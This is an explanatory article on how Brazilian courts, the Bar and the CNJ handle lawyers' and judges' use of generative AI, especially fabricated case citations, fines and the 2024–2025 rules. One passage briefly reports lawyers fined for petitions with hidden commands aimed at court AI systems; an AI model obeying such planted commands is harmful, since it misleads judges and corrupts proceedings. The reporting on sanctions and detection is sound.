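# AI-fabricated citations by Brazilian lawyers: court sanctions, the Bar's 2024 recommendation and the rules for judges

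## Who may punish a lawyer for a false filing, and the electoral court's fine of April 2023

Since 2023, Brazilian judges have been punishing lawyers or their clients over court filings written with generative AI, such as ChatGPT. Most of these cases involve fabricated citations, meaning rulings, quotations or legal sources that do not exist or whose real content differs from what the lawyer claims. The sanctions range from a rebuke in a written decision to a fine or a report to the Brazilian Bar Association (Ordem dos Advogados do Brasil, OAB, or "the Bar"). The Bar's Federal Council responded in November 2024 by approving guidelines, Recommendation 001/2024. In 2025 the National Council of Justice (Conselho Nacional de Justiça, CNJ) adopted binding rules on AI inside the courts.

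Judges have handled these cases under laws older than the technology, mainly the Code of Civil Procedure of 2015 and the Statute of the Legal Profession of 1994. Those laws split the power to punish between the courts and the Bar. The exact division is still disputed, especially whether a judge may fine the lawyer rather than the client.

### How a language model invents a ruling

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly picking a likely continuation of the text so far, based on patterns in a very large body of writing. Brazilian case citations follow a rigid format, with an abbreviation for the type of appeal, a number, the reporting justice's name, a panel and a date. A model trained on thousands of them can fill in each part with something plausible, but it can't check the citation against real cases unless someone has connected it to a database of rulings.

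In February 2023 João Paulo Schoucair (2023), a member of the CNJ, quoted a warning from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in *Procedimento de Controle Administrativo*. OpenAI warned that the program writes answers that seem plausible but are wrong or meaningless, and that this is hard to correct. *Cartilha para o uso ético da IA na prática jurídica*, a later guide by the Bar's Rio de Janeiro section (OAB-RJ) for its members, lists the typical errors: invented judgments, articles of law that appear in no statute, apocryphal or distorted scholarship, and foreign law mixed with Brazilian law. The guide attributes the danger to style, because text that looks legal carries unearned authority.

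### What the Bar, the CNJ and the courts control

Lawyers in Brazil must register with the Bar to practise, and only the Bar can censure, suspend or expel them. Its state sections try most disciplinary cases, while the Federal Council sets national rules. The CNJ oversees the administration of the courts and the conduct of judges, but has no power over lawyers. A committee opinion in the CNJ's *Procedimento de Controle Administrativo* (2024) describes the council's review procedure as a check on the legality of administrative acts by members or bodies of the judiciary.

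Within a lawsuit, a judge can reject a filing, fine a litigant and report a lawyer to the Bar. The Superior Court of Justice (STJ) is the highest court for questions about federal statutes such as the Code of Civil Procedure, and the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) is the highest court for election cases. The Supreme Federal Court (STF) decides constitutional questions and also hears complaints that a lower court has disobeyed one of its binding rulings.

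### The two fines in the Code of Civil Procedure

Article 77 of the Code sets duties for the parties, their lawyers and anyone else who takes part in a case. They must state the facts truthfully (item I), refrain from claims or defences they know to be baseless (item II) and avoid useless or unnecessary acts (item III). They must also obey court orders (item IV) and leave the disputed property as it is (item VI).

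The penalty for breaching these duties varies. The contempt fine, for an "act against the dignity of justice", applies only to breaches of items IV and VI. A lawyer who cites an invented ruling has usually not disobeyed an order or tampered with property, so the bad-faith fine in articles 79 to 81 fits better. Article 80 defines bad-faith litigation to include altering the truth of the facts, acting recklessly in any step of the case and raising a manifestly unfounded incident. Recklessness matters most here because a judge can find it in a lawyer who pasted in a chatbot's answer without checking it, even if there is no proof that the lawyer meant to deceive.

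| | Bad-faith fine (arts. 79–81) | Contempt fine (art. 77, §§ 2–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | The list in art. 80, including altering facts and reckless acts | Disobeying or obstructing court orders; unlawfully altering disputed property |
| Size | More than 1% and less than 10% of the adjusted value of the case | Up to 20% of the value of the case |
| Case worth R$100,000 | Between R$1,000 and R$10,000 | Up to R$20,000 |
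| Case of trivial or unquantifiable value | Up to ten minimum wages (R$16,210 in 2026) | Up to ten minimum wages (R$16,210 in 2026) |
| Who receives the money | The opposing party | The state or federal treasury |

The value of the case is the sum the plaintiff assigns to the claim at the outset. Under this scale, a bad-faith litigant in a suit with no monetary value can be fined more than one in a suit worth R$100,000. The judge may also order the bad-faith litigant to compensate the other side for its losses and pay its legal fees and expenses, so the litigant often owes more than the fine.

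### What the Bar can do to the lawyer

Paragraph 6 of article 77 exempts lawyers, whether they work in private practice or for the state, from paragraphs 2 to 5 and therefore from the contempt fine. The judge must instead write to their professional body, which investigates any disciplinary liability. Public defenders and prosecutors are also exempt from the fine.

The Statute of the Legal Profession governs lawyers at the Bar. Article 32 makes them answerable for what they do in practice with intent or through negligence. A lawyer shares liability for a client's reckless suit only if the two colluded to harm the other side, and the injured party must prove this in a separate action. Of the disciplinary offences listed in Article 34, item XIV comes closest to covering fabricated citations. It prohibits distorting the content of a statute, a scholarly quotation or a ruling to confuse the opponent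 or deceive the judge.

The ban on distorting rulings is an imperfect fit for invented ones. A lawyer could argue that a ruling that does not exist cannot be distorted, though an ethics tribunal could answer that inventing a precedent is the most complete way of distorting the case law. The words "in order to" are the bigger obstacle, since a lawyer who believed the chatbot did not intend to deceive anyone. Other provisions do not require that intent. Item IX of the same article covers harm to a client's interests through gross negligence, and a breach of the Bar's Code of Ethics is punishable in itself. OAB-RJ tells its members that using AI without reviewing the output is in many cases gross negligence, and that ignorance of the technology is no excuse.

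The penalty for an offence under item XIV or item IX is censure. The Bar may reduce this to a private warning that is not entered on the lawyer's record if there are mitigating circumstances, or add a fine of one to ten times the annual membership fee if there are aggravating ones. A first fabricated citation will therefore rarely lead to suspension or expulsion. A repeat offender faces suspension from practice throughout the country for 30 days to 12 months, and after three suspensions the Bar can expel the lawyer.

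### Whether a judge may fine the lawyer personally

Paragraph 6 of article 77 clearly bars judges from imposing the contempt fine on lawyers. The Code is less explicit about the bad-faith fine in article 81, because paragraph 6 refers only to the paragraphs of article 77. A judge who wants the lawyer to pay can therefore argue that the bad-faith fine is not excluded, and that article 77 imposes its duties on lawyers as well as parties. But article 79 covers those who litigate in bad faith "as plaintiff, defendant or intervener", and a lawyer acting for a client is none of these.

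The Supreme Court's main ruling on the subject predates the present Code. In 2003 it decided ADI 2652, a direct action of unconstitutionality, which challenges a statute in the abstract and binds all other courts. The case concerned article 14 of the 1973 Code, which allowed a fine of up to 20% for obstructing court orders but exempted lawyers "subject exclusively" to the Bar's statutes. Read literally, the exemption excluded government lawyers, who also answer to civil-service rules. The Court found that this exclusion violated equality and the constitutional protection of lawyers in their professional acts, and held that the exemption covers all lawyers acting as lawyers in court.

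Twenty-three years later, a lawyer from Manacapuru, in the state of Amazonas, relied on that ruling. A small-claims judge there had dismissed suits for moral damages that he had brought for clients, and had fined him personally 10% of the value of each case for bad-faith litigation. He listed 29 such cases. He was accused of "predatory litigation", the mass filing of abusive suits, and AI was not involved. He denied the accusation and said that his clients had all come to court to confirm that they knew him. He also argued that even if he had acted in bad faith, he could not be fined in the same proceedings, and that exempting only government lawyers would revive the discrimination that the Supreme Court had struck down.

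Justice Dias Toffoli annulled the fines on 27 March 2026 in *Reclamação 92.119 Amazonas*. He held that ADI 2652, a ruling on the 1973 Code, also governs fines under the 2015 Code because the legislature had changed nothing of substance. Paragraph 6 now names both public and private lawyers, as the Court had already read the old text to do. He added that the bad-faith provisions, articles 80 and 81, stand in a section on the liability "of the parties" for procedural damage. Judges under the old Code had tried to get round ADI 2652 by citing neighbouring articles, and the Court had quashed those fines. Toffoli called the Manacapuru judge's reliance on the bad-faith provisions a "subterfuge" of the same kind. He said that a judge who suspects professional misconduct should report it to the Bar.

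Toffoli's reasoning is persuasive on the text but has weaker support in precedent. ADI 2652 dealt with contempt. To extend it to bad faith, he relied on a full-court decision of 2009, Rcl 5.133, in which Justice Cármen Lúcia set aside a bad-faith fine on a federal attorney. She left open whether the finding of bad faith was correct and held the personal fine improper because the attorney was neither a party nor an intervener. Toffoli also decided alone, before hearing from whoever would benefit from the fines, and described his examination as the summary kind proper to interim relief. A later panel could disagree. Still, his argument depends on the lawyer's position in the case rather than the type of misconduct, so it would equally protect a lawyer who filed invented rulings and one who filed too many lawsuits.

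If he is right, a judge who finds a fabricated citation can fine the client and write to the Bar. The judge can also refer the case without imposing a fine. In May 2026 Justice Schietti of the STJ sent the Bar a petition with non-existent citations and left it to decide what to do (Souza, 2026, *Ministro apontou “alucinações” e erros em petição de advogado*). A fined client probably never read the petition and would have to sue the lawyer to get the money back, which helps to explain why judges keep fining lawyers instead. Practice is not uniform even in the Supreme Court. Two justices voted in September 2026 to fine a lawyer over a petition containing hidden commands to AI systems (Macia, 2026, *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*), and one of them fined another lawyer for the same conduct (Pontes, 2026, *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*).

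### The amicus request written by ChatGPT

The electoral court (TSE) imposed its fine three years before the Manacapuru decision, when ChatGPT was about five months old. The fullest account is by Beto Simonetti (2023), then national president of the Bar, in *Sobre advocacia e tecnologias disruptivas*, a magazine article published in July 2023. In April 2023 a lawyer asked to join a case before the TSE as *amicus curiae*, a non-party who offers the court arguments. ChatGPT had written the petition, as the lawyer openly acknowledged. The text included an admission that its arguments in favour of the suit "may not be the best". The lawyer called this use of the program a "protest" against the use of such technology in law.

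Justice Benedito Gonçalves refused the request, imposed a bad-faith fine of R$2,600, and warned that the fine would double if the lawyer did it again. The amount is close to two monthly minimum wages, which were R$1,302 each at the time. That would be consistent with the rule for cases without a monetary value, though Simonetti does not say how the justice set the amount.

There is no evidence that the petition contained a fabricated citation. Simonetti mentions none, though he presented the case as an example of worrying misuse. On his account the lawyer misled nobody, although commentators often list the fine alongside later ones for invented precedents. The lawyer seems to have been fined for using a court filing as a stunt. The chapter of OAB-RJ's guide on lawyers punished or investigated over AI omits the case and begins with rulings from 2025.

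Simonetti gives neither the case number nor the justice's reasons. The request may have been filed in AIJE 0600814-85, the best-known suit then before Gonçalves, in which the Democratic Labour Party accused former president Jair Bolsonaro of abusing his office at a July 2022 meeting with foreign ambassadors. But Gonçalves was also handling other suits from the 2022 election, and Simonetti's article does not connect the fine to any of them. A TSE resolution of 2016 excludes the *amicus curiae* from electoral cases, so the request faced an obstacle unrelated to ChatGPT in any of these suits.

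The Bolsonaro suit shows how Gonçalves thought about bad-faith fines that spring. He had warned both sides that he would fine anyone who asked for evidence merely to cause delay, and Bolsonaro's lawyers called the warning a threat. Gonçalves (2023), in *Ação de Investigação Judicial Eleitoral nº 0600814-85*, recounts replying that a warning lets the parties adjust their conduct in advance and matches the duty in article 77 not to perform useless acts. He added that it had worked, because the defence's next requests were focused enough for him to grant them all. By that reasoning, a petition filed as a protest by someone who doubts its arguments comes close to a useless act, and a promise to double the fine on repetition is the same kind of advance warning. This is an inference from another dispute, not a record of why he fined the lawyer.

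The fine also conflicts less with the Supreme Court's case law than it first appears to. By Simonetti's description, the lawyer personally sought to enter the case, apparently without a client. Someone who asks to intervene for themselves is acting as a litigant, and article 79 covers interveners. Such a person could not obviously rely on Cármen Lúcia's 2009 objection that the attorney was neither a party nor an intervener. The episode is therefore weak authority for fining lawyers who file false citations for clients.

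### Simonetti's view of ChatGPT and the request to the CNJ

Simonetti used the episode to argue that lawyers should be cautious about ChatGPT but not hostile to it. Lawyers were asking whether a program that could apparently draft contracts and pass the Bar's entrance exam would replace them. He told them it would not, noting that clients had been able to search Google for years and still came to law offices. He warned that ChatGPT was not built as a source for research or professional consultation. Its answers were coherent but not necessarily correct, precise or current, and its training data stopped in September 2021. He also raised doubts about personal data and security. But he said it could free time for legal thinking if lawyers used it to suggest approaches or help with drafting, and that those who mastered it would have an advantage. He added that the courts already automated some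 of their work. The STJ had a system called Athos for sorting repetitive cases, and the STF had one called Victor for screening appeals.

He warned in his article that the program could be wrong, but not that it could make up a precedent complete with number and date, a problem that would soon appear in many reported cases. In the same year, an American court fined two lawyers over a brief full of AI-invented cases, an episode that OAB-RJ later included in its guide.

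Simonetti wrote that the TSE case had prompted a request for the CNJ to regulate the matter, but he does not identify the request. A proceeding on ChatGPT was already open at the CNJ before the fine, but it concerned judges. The applicant wanted the CNJ to forbid judges to use ChatGPT in their decisions and to allow it only for recreation. The applicant's arguments included a test in which ChatGPT had missed Brazil's statute on genocide. On 17 February 2023, Schoucair refused an interim ban because the applicant had not shown that any Brazilian judge was using ChatGPT. He noted that the CNJ already had a 2020 resolution on AI and sent the file to its technology committee.

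The committee found that resolution out of date because it was designed for tools that courts would build or commission, not for public chatbots that any judge could use. The committee advised rejecting the request on procedural grounds, as it challenged no particular administrative act, but called the issue pressing and proposed a working group. On 21 June 2024 the full CNJ unanimously rejected the request, noting that such a group was already at work. The seats reserved for the Bar's representatives were vacant that day, so the legal profession had no vote. A different outcome could not have applied to filings like the one before the TSE, since rules on how lawyers use AI had to come from the Bar or Congress.

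## The Bar's recommendation of November 2024 and the debate over a binding rule

The Bar took up the question of lawyers' own use of AI in mid-2024, more than a year after the electoral court's fine. In Recommendation 001/2024, it told lawyers to check whatever a generative AI system gives them before it reaches a court, and to get the client's signed consent before using AI at all. The consent requirement goes much further than the checking requirement, was added to the text late and fits badly with the clauses around it.

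### From the observatory's proposal to the vote

On 17 July 2024 Rodrigo Badaró Almeida de Castro, coordinator of the Federal Council's new observatory on cybersecurity, AI and data protection, proposed a set of guidelines to the Council. Francisco Queiroz Caputo Neto, a councillor for the Federal District, was the rapporteur, who had to study the proposal and propose a decision. In *Proposição n. 49.0000.2024.007325-9/COP*, Caputo Neto (2024) relayed the observatory's reasons, which were that models may have learned from wrong or biased data and that lawyers should not let AI lower the quality of their work or put incorrect case law before the courts. He added that AI had already caused controversy in the judiciary through indiscriminate use and errors, but cited no case.

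Caputo Neto gave a first vote on 21 October. On 11 November he withdrew it and adopted additions by Carlos José Santos da Silva, a councillor for São Paulo. The full council unanimously approved the expanded text that day, and the Bar's electronic gazette published it on 14 November as the Conselho Federal da OAB's *Recomendação n. 001/2024* (2024).

Silva contributed ten new items and reworded the clause on revision. According to Caputo Neto, Silva presented these changes at the session where they were approved, which would have left the other councillors little time to study them. The changes may have circulated earlier, since the rewritten vote still carries the October date.

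### Applicable law and confidentiality

The recommendation has five parts. Part 1 reminds lawyers that generative AI is subject to existing law, including the Statute, the Bar's Code of Ethics, the data protection law and the Code of Civil Procedure.

Part 2 deals with what a lawyer types or uploads. The lawyer must protect professional secrecy and watch for details that could accidentally identify the client (item 2.1). The supplier should keep the data secure and let users exclude it from training (2.2), and its privacy policy should state why it shares data (2.3). A law firm that uses a chatbot to answer enquiries must tell people they are dealing with a machine, and must not let it do work the law reserves to lawyers (2.4). São Paulo's item 2.5 repeats Part 1's requirement that lawyers observe the data protection law before they enter confidential data.

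### Checking case law and supervising others

Part 3, on ethical practice, contains the rules on fabricated citations. The observatory wrote item 3.2, which calls for "special attention" when a lawyer uses generative AI to look for scholarship and case law. The lawyer must strictly observe article 77 of the Code of Civil Procedure, particularly the duty to present truthful information in court. This applies even when a technological tool collected the information, so a lawyer can't shift responsibility to the program.

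Item 3.2 also reads article 77 slightly more broadly than its text. The Code's duty of truth concerns the facts of the case, and it is debatable whether the existence of a precedent is such a fact. The Bar's wording, "information presented in court", covers both the facts of the case and the existence of precedents. A judge who wants to treat a fabricated citation as a breach of truthfulness can cite this reading, though it does not bind the courts.

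São Paulo's item 3.7 is more practical. Lawyers who use AI in litigation must ensure the information they give the court is accurate and verified. They must review every AI output in full before filing it, and may not rely on AI alone for arguments or documents. The word "verified" matters most, because a lawyer can read an invented ruling in full without noticing anything wrong. Only a search for the ruling in a reliable source will expose it, and the item does not explicitly require that search.

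The rest of Part 3 concerns competence and supervision. Lawyers may not hand over professional judgement to an unsupervised system (3.1), and excessive dependence on AI is inconsistent with legal practice (3.3). Lawyers should reasonably understand the technology and its terms of use (3.4), and their teams should receive continuing training (3.5). São Paulo's item 3.8 is similar but more strongly worded, stating that lawyers "must" adequately understand the tools, keep up to date and consult specialists when necessary.

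Item 3.6, also from São Paulo, requires law firm partners and lawyers in management posts to ensure supervision of AI use by associates, hired lawyers, trainees and non-lawyer assistants. To do so, they must set clear policies on cybersecurity and permitted uses, provide training, and monitor compliance. A partner who signs a petition drafted by a trainee could hardly answer a complaint by blaming the trainee. The item is less clear about a lawyer who works with only one trainee, since that lawyer may be neither a partner nor a manager. Item 3.7 would still apply to anything that lawyer files.

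Supervision can also become a formality. Crespo (2026) argues in *Quem decide quando a IA recomenda?* that safeguards should focus less on whether a lawyer is present than on whether the lawyer has real power to reject the AI's recommendations. Item 3.6 would not fully meet that test, because a firm could write the policy, hold the training and keep the records while giving a junior lawyer too little time to check twenty precedents before a deadline.

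### Signed consent from the client

Under the observatory's version of Part 4, lawyers were to be open with clients but could choose how. São Paulo added a formal consent procedure. In Silva's proposal, the procedure's six clauses followed the observatory's three items as a single block, numbered 4.4.1 to 4.4.6. The final version spread the clauses among those items.

| The observatory's item | São Paulo's additions under it |
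|---|---|
| 4.1: recommends transparency with the client about the intended use of generative AI | 4.1.1: the lawyer must formally tell the client before starting to use AI |
| 4.2: the lawyer may inform the client by contract, AI notice or other adequate means | 4.2.1: the lawyer must use a written document in clear language |
| 4.3: communication with the client can't consist only of AI-generated content, and the client may ask for a human | 4.3.1 to 4.3.4: the client signs or refuses, the lawyer keeps the document until the services end, and the procedure is "obligatory" at any stage where the lawyer uses AI |

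The document must explain why the lawyer wants to use AI, its benefits and limits in that case, the risks, the security measures and the possibility of human review. If the client refuses, the lawyer must respect the decision and describe other ways of doing the work. Item 4.3.4 applies the procedure to drafting, legal research, document analysis and any other activity connected with the client's defence.

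These clauses contradict each other. Item 4.1 recommends what 4.1.1 and 4.3.4 make compulsory. An AI notice on the firm's website may satisfy 4.2 but not 4.2.1, and certainly not the signature rule in 4.3.1. Lawyers must tell clients about the "possibility" of human review, although item 3.7 requires full review in litigation. The recommendation as a whole concerns generative AI, but 4.1.1 and 4.3.4 cover AI tools in general, which could include a search engine that only ranks judgments by relevance.

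Some of this looks like hurried editing. Item 3.8 refers to "this Provimento", the Bar's term for a binding regulation, and item 4.3.4 to "this article", although the recommendation has no articles. Silva's revision clause began "This norm", which was changed to "This RECOMMENDATION" in the final text, but the other two references were left uncorrected. The São Paulo text seems likely to have begun as a draft for a binding regulation, though the rapporteur's vote does not confirm it.

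One way to reconcile the clauses is to rely on the opening formula, in which the Conselho Federal da OAB resolved to "recommend" that the use of generative AI "consider" the guidelines that follow. On that reading, even the clauses with "must" describe good practice. Dias Filho (2026), in *Inteligência artificial (IA) na advocacia brasileira*, takes the stricter view that Part 4 creates an obligation to inform the client in writing, and that general consent in a fee agreement is not enough. The details required by 4.2.1 support his view on consent, because a standard clause can't describe the limits of a tool in a specific case. But his claim that Part 4 creates an obligation gives too little weight to the opening formula.

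Dias Filho compares the recommendation with the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. In his account, the American opinion requires specific informed consent before a lawyer enters confidential client information into an AI platform. The Brazilian rule is considerably wider, although he sees the two bodies as converging. Item 4.3.4 calls for a signed form even if a lawyer asks a chatbot only a general question about limitation periods and mentions no client, because the lawyer is doing legal research for a case.

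There is a good argument for some disclosure to clients, who may have to pay the fine for a lawyer's fabricated citation and whose confidential information the lawyer may upload. But signed consent does little to prevent such fines, because few clients can judge whether a precedent is real, and the lawyer must still check it. A narrower rule, limited to confidential data and to uses that materially affect the case, would serve clients' interests with less paperwork.

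### An appeal researched with a chatbot

A lawyer might want to use a chatbot to find precedents for an appeal after her client loses a suit against a health insurer that refused to pay for surgery. She would have a lot to do to follow every clause of the recommendation.

Before opening the program:

- She learns how it works, what errors it makes and what its terms of use allow (3.4, 3.8).
- She checks its security, its data-sharing policy and whether she can keep her material out of training (2.2, 2.3).
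- She gives the client a written explanation and obtains a signature (4.1.1, 4.2.1, 4.3.1). If the client refuses, she does the research another way (4.3.2).

During the search:

- She leaves out the client's name and any combination of diagnosis, hospital and dates that would reveal who the client is (2.1).
- She uses the answers as leads and decides herself which arguments to make (3.1, 3.3).

After the search, and before filing:

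- She looks up each ruling and confirms that it exists and supports her point (3.2, 3.7).
- She reviews all the AI-generated text in full and supplies her own legal analysis (3.7).
- She keeps the signed document until her services end (4.3.3).

If the lawyer works in a firm, its partners should already have told her which tools she may use and trained her to use them (3.6). The recommendation does not require her to tell the court or the insurer that she used AI.

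In July 2026 the Bar launched OpenDetector, a free tool that flags false laws and precedents in documents (Mac Cord, 2026, *OAB lança ferramenta gratuita para detectar uso de IA em documentos*). A lawyer could run the appeal through it before filing. Even with a clean result, item 3.7 would still require competent human analysis, for instance of whether a real ruling supports the argument.

Under the retention rule, the lawyer may throw away the signed document once her services end, even though a client could complain to the Bar after that. A cautious lawyer would keep it longer, along with some record of how she verified the precedents.

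### The force of a recommendation without a penalty

The recommendation contains no penalty clause and creates no disciplinary offence. The Federal Council based it on article 54, item III, of the Statute, which charges the council with protecting the dignity and independence of the profession. The recommendation does not invoke item V, which empowers the council to issue provimentos and the Code of Ethics. The Bar therefore can't discipline a lawyer simply for departing from Recommendation 001/2024.

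An ethics tribunal can still use the recommendation as evidence of what a careful lawyer does, which matters because one of the Statute's offences requires gross negligence. If a lawyer files five invented rulings, the tribunal has to decide how careless that was. Since November 2024 it has been able to note that the Bar's guidelines warned of wrong information and asked lawyers to verify it. The lawyer could reply that a recommendation is optional, but would then need to explain what other precaution made checking unnecessary, which would be hard to do.

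The Code of Ethics is another source of duties for lawyers who use AI. The recommendation's preamble cites the Code's duties of truthfulness, loyalty and good faith. Dias Filho argues that its duties of competence, diligence and secrecy also apply to AI, although the Code never mentions it, and that diligence requires lawyers to personally check every source the tool produces. He treats ignorance of the tool's limits as a lack of competence, so it can't mitigate the fault. By similar reasoning, he argues that negligent supervision of the tool's output would be enough to make a lawyer liable in a civil claim.

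These arguments apply well to unverified case law but poorly to a missing consent form, so the strictest part of the recommendation has the weakest legal support. Suppose the lawyer in the health-insurance appeal removes all identifying data, checks every ruling and wins, but never asks the client to sign a consent form. Her conduct fits no obvious offence in the Statute. If she had uploaded the client's medical records to an insecure service, the Bar could pursue her for breaching professional secrecy without relying on the consent clause.

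The recommendation has nonetheless had some support within the profession. CESA's *Relatório de Atividades* (2026), the annual report of an association of law firms, records a speaker praising it for encouraging and regulating AI instead of opposing it.

### Lawyers' views before and after debate

In 2026 the Bar worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Brazilian research and teaching institute IDP to test opinion on stricter duties. The method compares people's opinions before and after they have studied and discussed a question. *Pesquisa com 18 mil advogados revela opiniões sobre uso de IA* (Lopes, 2026) reported the first results, which the researchers presented in Brasília on 24 August.

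The researchers sent questionnaires to about 250,000 lawyers and received 18,668 answers, a response rate of roughly 7.5%. They selected about 2,900 of these respondents for the deliberation stage, seeking to preserve the profession's regional balance. Some of those selected received information on competing positions and debated the proposals, while others served as a control group.

| Proposal | Support before deliberation | Support after | Control group |
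|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers must tell clients when AI influences filings, strategy or the handling of data in third-party systems | 48.7% | 37% | Support rose |
| Contracts with digital platforms must protect data and professional secrecy, or the lawyer is liable | 79.4% | 51.5% | Little change |
| The Bar should create a single identity-verification platform against fake lawyers | 91.9% | 75.9% | Little change |
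| Court-case data must be stored in Brazil | 54% | 42.7% | Not reported |

Barely a third of those who deliberated in the survey supported a duty to tell the client when AI influences certain work. Recommendation 001/2024 is stricter, since it says the lawyer should obtain the client's signed consent whenever AI is used in the client's defence. It seems unlikely that more participants would support that. Even before the debate, supporters of disclosure fell short of a majority, almost two years after the Federal Council had unanimously approved the consent rule.

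The proposal on platform contracts bears most directly on liability, and support for it fell by 27.9 percentage points, the largest drop of the four. It combines a contractual requirement with a threat to hold the lawyer responsible, and it also concerns data protection. The figures can't show which part lost support, so the drop doesn't establish that lawyers want to escape responsibility for fabricated citations.

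Because the study had a control group, outside events are unlikely to explain why support fell on disclosure and contracts. But the comparison doesn't show whether the information, the experts or the other participants' arguments changed people's minds. Support fell for all four proposals in the table, so deliberation may have made lawyers warier of new duties in general, although Lopes notes that some other proposals did not lose support. The response rate was also so low that the 18,668 lawyers may differ from the profession as a whole, perhaps by being more interested in AI. Clients, whom the disclosure duty is meant to protect, did not take part as a group.

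### The Bar's plans for regulation in 2026

On 11 June 2026 the Federal Council announced a national plan to integrate AI into legal practice, according to Justiça em Foco's *Conselho Federal da OAB anuncia plano nacional para integrar inteligência artificial* (2026). *OAB e Stanford lançam pesquisa nacional sobre impacto da IA na advocacia* (Mac Cord, 2026) describes the OAB's study with Stanford as the plan's central pillar and a basis for national guidelines on ethical, safe and responsible use. Those guidelines could be another recommendation rather than a binding rule.

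The São Paulo section's action against a legal technology company set off a debate on how far regulation should go. Aragão (2026) took up that debate in October in *A advocacia entre o “Enter” na inovação ou o Delete na IA*. On 23 November Paulo Siqueira, president of the Bar's Federal District section, called for a responsible debate on regulating AI at a conference in Salvador, according to TARDE's *Precisa enfrentar com responsabilidade", diz presidente da OAB-DF sobre regulamentação da IA* (2026). Two days later Simonetti, the Bar's national president, said he expected regulation and the use of AI in the profession, according to TARDE's *Presidente da OAB prevê regulamentação da IA e uso da ferramenta* (2026). No draft provimento appears to have been made public by early December.

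A binding provimento could settle the contradictions in Part 4 and remove the argument that the duties are optional. It could not add an offence to the Statute, which only Congress can amend. But the Federal Council could add a duty to verify AI-assisted research to the Code of Ethics, and a breach of the Code is itself punishable. A tribunal could then censure a lawyer for an unchecked citation without finding gross negligence or intent to deceive. The council could add this duty without keeping the signed consent form.

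## The 2025 rules for judges compared with the Bar's recommendation

By late 2026, judges had been working under a binding regulation for more than a year, while the Bar was still discussing one for lawyers. The CNJ adopted the judges' rules, Resolution 615/2025, in March 2025. They let judges use public chatbots to help prepare decisions, provided they check the output and take full responsibility for it. This checking requirement is close to the Bar's recommendation for lawyers. The two texts differ most on whom the user has to tell about using AI.

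### The 2020 resolution and the invented precedents of 2023

The CNJ's technology committee pointed out that the CNJ's 2020 rules on AI, Resolution 332/2020, did not suit public chatbots. The rules required training data to come from secure and preferably governmental sources, and systems had to let a judge supervise them. A court can meet those conditions with its own tool, but a judge using ChatGPT can't, because the judge has no control over the training data and no way to audit it.

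In 2023 Jefferson Rodrigues, a federal judge in Acre, signed a decision based on STJ rulings that did not exist. According to *Judge allegedly invented thesis using ChatGPT* (Neri, 2023), the losing side's lawyer noticed and reported it to the inspectorate of the federal courts of the 1st Region. The CNJ summoned Rodrigues to explain. *Brazil judge under probe for AI errors in ruling* (ABS-CBN News) reports that he replied that a "trusted advisor" had written the text with AI's help.

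The region's inspector, Néviton Guedes, wrote to all its judges and staff on 31 October 2023. TRF1's *Circular Coger 33/2023* (2023) recommended that they not search for precedents with open generative tools that the judiciary's oversight bodies had not approved. Guedes had no rule on chatbots to cite, so he derived the judge's duty to supervise from clauses of Resolution 332 on how court systems should work. He also warned that judges remained responsible. The circular mentions the invented precedents but does not name Rodrigues or announce a sanction.

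The outcome of the CNJ's inquiry is unclear. OAB-RJ's guide lists a case in which a 1st Region judge's use of ChatGPT led to "corrective recommendations" from the inspectorate, which may refer only to Guedes's circular. The guide also lists a 2023 case from Minas Gerais, also involving non-existent STJ rulings and a CNJ investigation. It seems to have listed the Acre case twice, since the authorities said in November 2023 that the Acre case was the first of its kind in the country.

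The guide's other example comes from the state of Maranhão, where a judge's output rose from about 80 judgments a month to 969 in August 2024. The state inspectorate opened an inquiry and found signs of improper AI use. The guide does not mention any fabricated citations or give the outcome of the inquiry. None of its three entries records a penalty, although the heading describes the judges as "investigated and sanctioned".

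### The CNJ's survey of 2024

In May and June 2024 the CNJ sent a questionnaire to every active judge and court employee. *O uso da Inteligência Artificial Generativa no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro* (Maranhão, 2024) reports that 1,681 judges (9.1% of the total) and 16,844 staff (6%) replied. Among respondents, 49.4% of judges and 49.5% of staff had used generative AI, including for private purposes, but only about a sixth of all respondents had used it for work. Most users relied on free public versions.

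About 15% of the judges who had used generative AI had looked up case law with it, or under a tenth of all the judges who replied. But in answer to a separate question about how often they consulted various sources of case law, 412 judges, about a quarter of those who replied, said they used ChatGPT or a similar tool at least occasionally. Maranhão does not reconcile the two results, so the real share is uncertain. About 70% of the judges thought generative AI would be useful for looking up case law, including many who had never tried it.

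The respondents resembled the judiciary as a whole in age and gender, which Maranhão treats as evidence that the sample was not skewed. People curious about AI may still have been more likely to respond.

The survey also suggests that a judge may not know when a draft comes from a chatbot. Only 284 of the 1,681 judges said an aide had told them about using generative AI at work. Some of the other judges' aides presumably did not use it, so the figure doesn't show how many used it without telling the judge. Of the 284, 178 encouraged the practice and only 51 said they had reviewed the work more carefully because of it.

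### What Resolution 615/2025 allows

The CNJ first planned to amend Resolution 332, and its September 2024 draft (CNJ, 2024) still took that form. By 12 December, the working group had approved a completely new text, which the full council accepted on 18 February 2025. The preamble to the CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) cites the technology committee's opinion and gives the same reason for replacing Resolution 332. The new resolution took effect in July 2025 and repealed the old one.

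Article 19 governs language models available on the internet. Judges and staff may use them to support management or decisions, preferably through access that their court provides and monitors. If the court has no AI tool specially trained for judicial work, they may take out a private subscription or open an account themselves, on these conditions:

- They must undergo training in the tools' limits, risks and proper use.
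- The tool may only assist. The judge must guide, interpret, verify and review its output, and remains fully responsible for the decision and for the information in it.
- The supplier may not use court users' data to train its models, or for any other purpose without express authorisation.
- Users may not put confidential or sealed material into private or external tools, unless they anonymise it first or effective technical safeguards protect it.
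- They may not use such tools for anything the resolution classes as high or excessive risk.

Under the last condition, reaching a conclusion on how a rule or precedent applies to the facts of a case is high risk, while drafting supporting text for a ruling is low risk, as long as the judge gives the instructions and settles the final version. A judge with a private subscription may therefore decide that an insurer must pay for surgery and ask a chatbot to help write up that decision, but may not ask it who should win. Readers of the finished ruling could not easily tell which the judge had done.

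The resolution relies on verification rather than a specific ban on looking up case law with AI, so it is more permissive than Guedes's circular. Under the resolution, Rodrigues could not have shifted responsibility to an adviser, because judges are responsible for the information in their decisions as well as the result.

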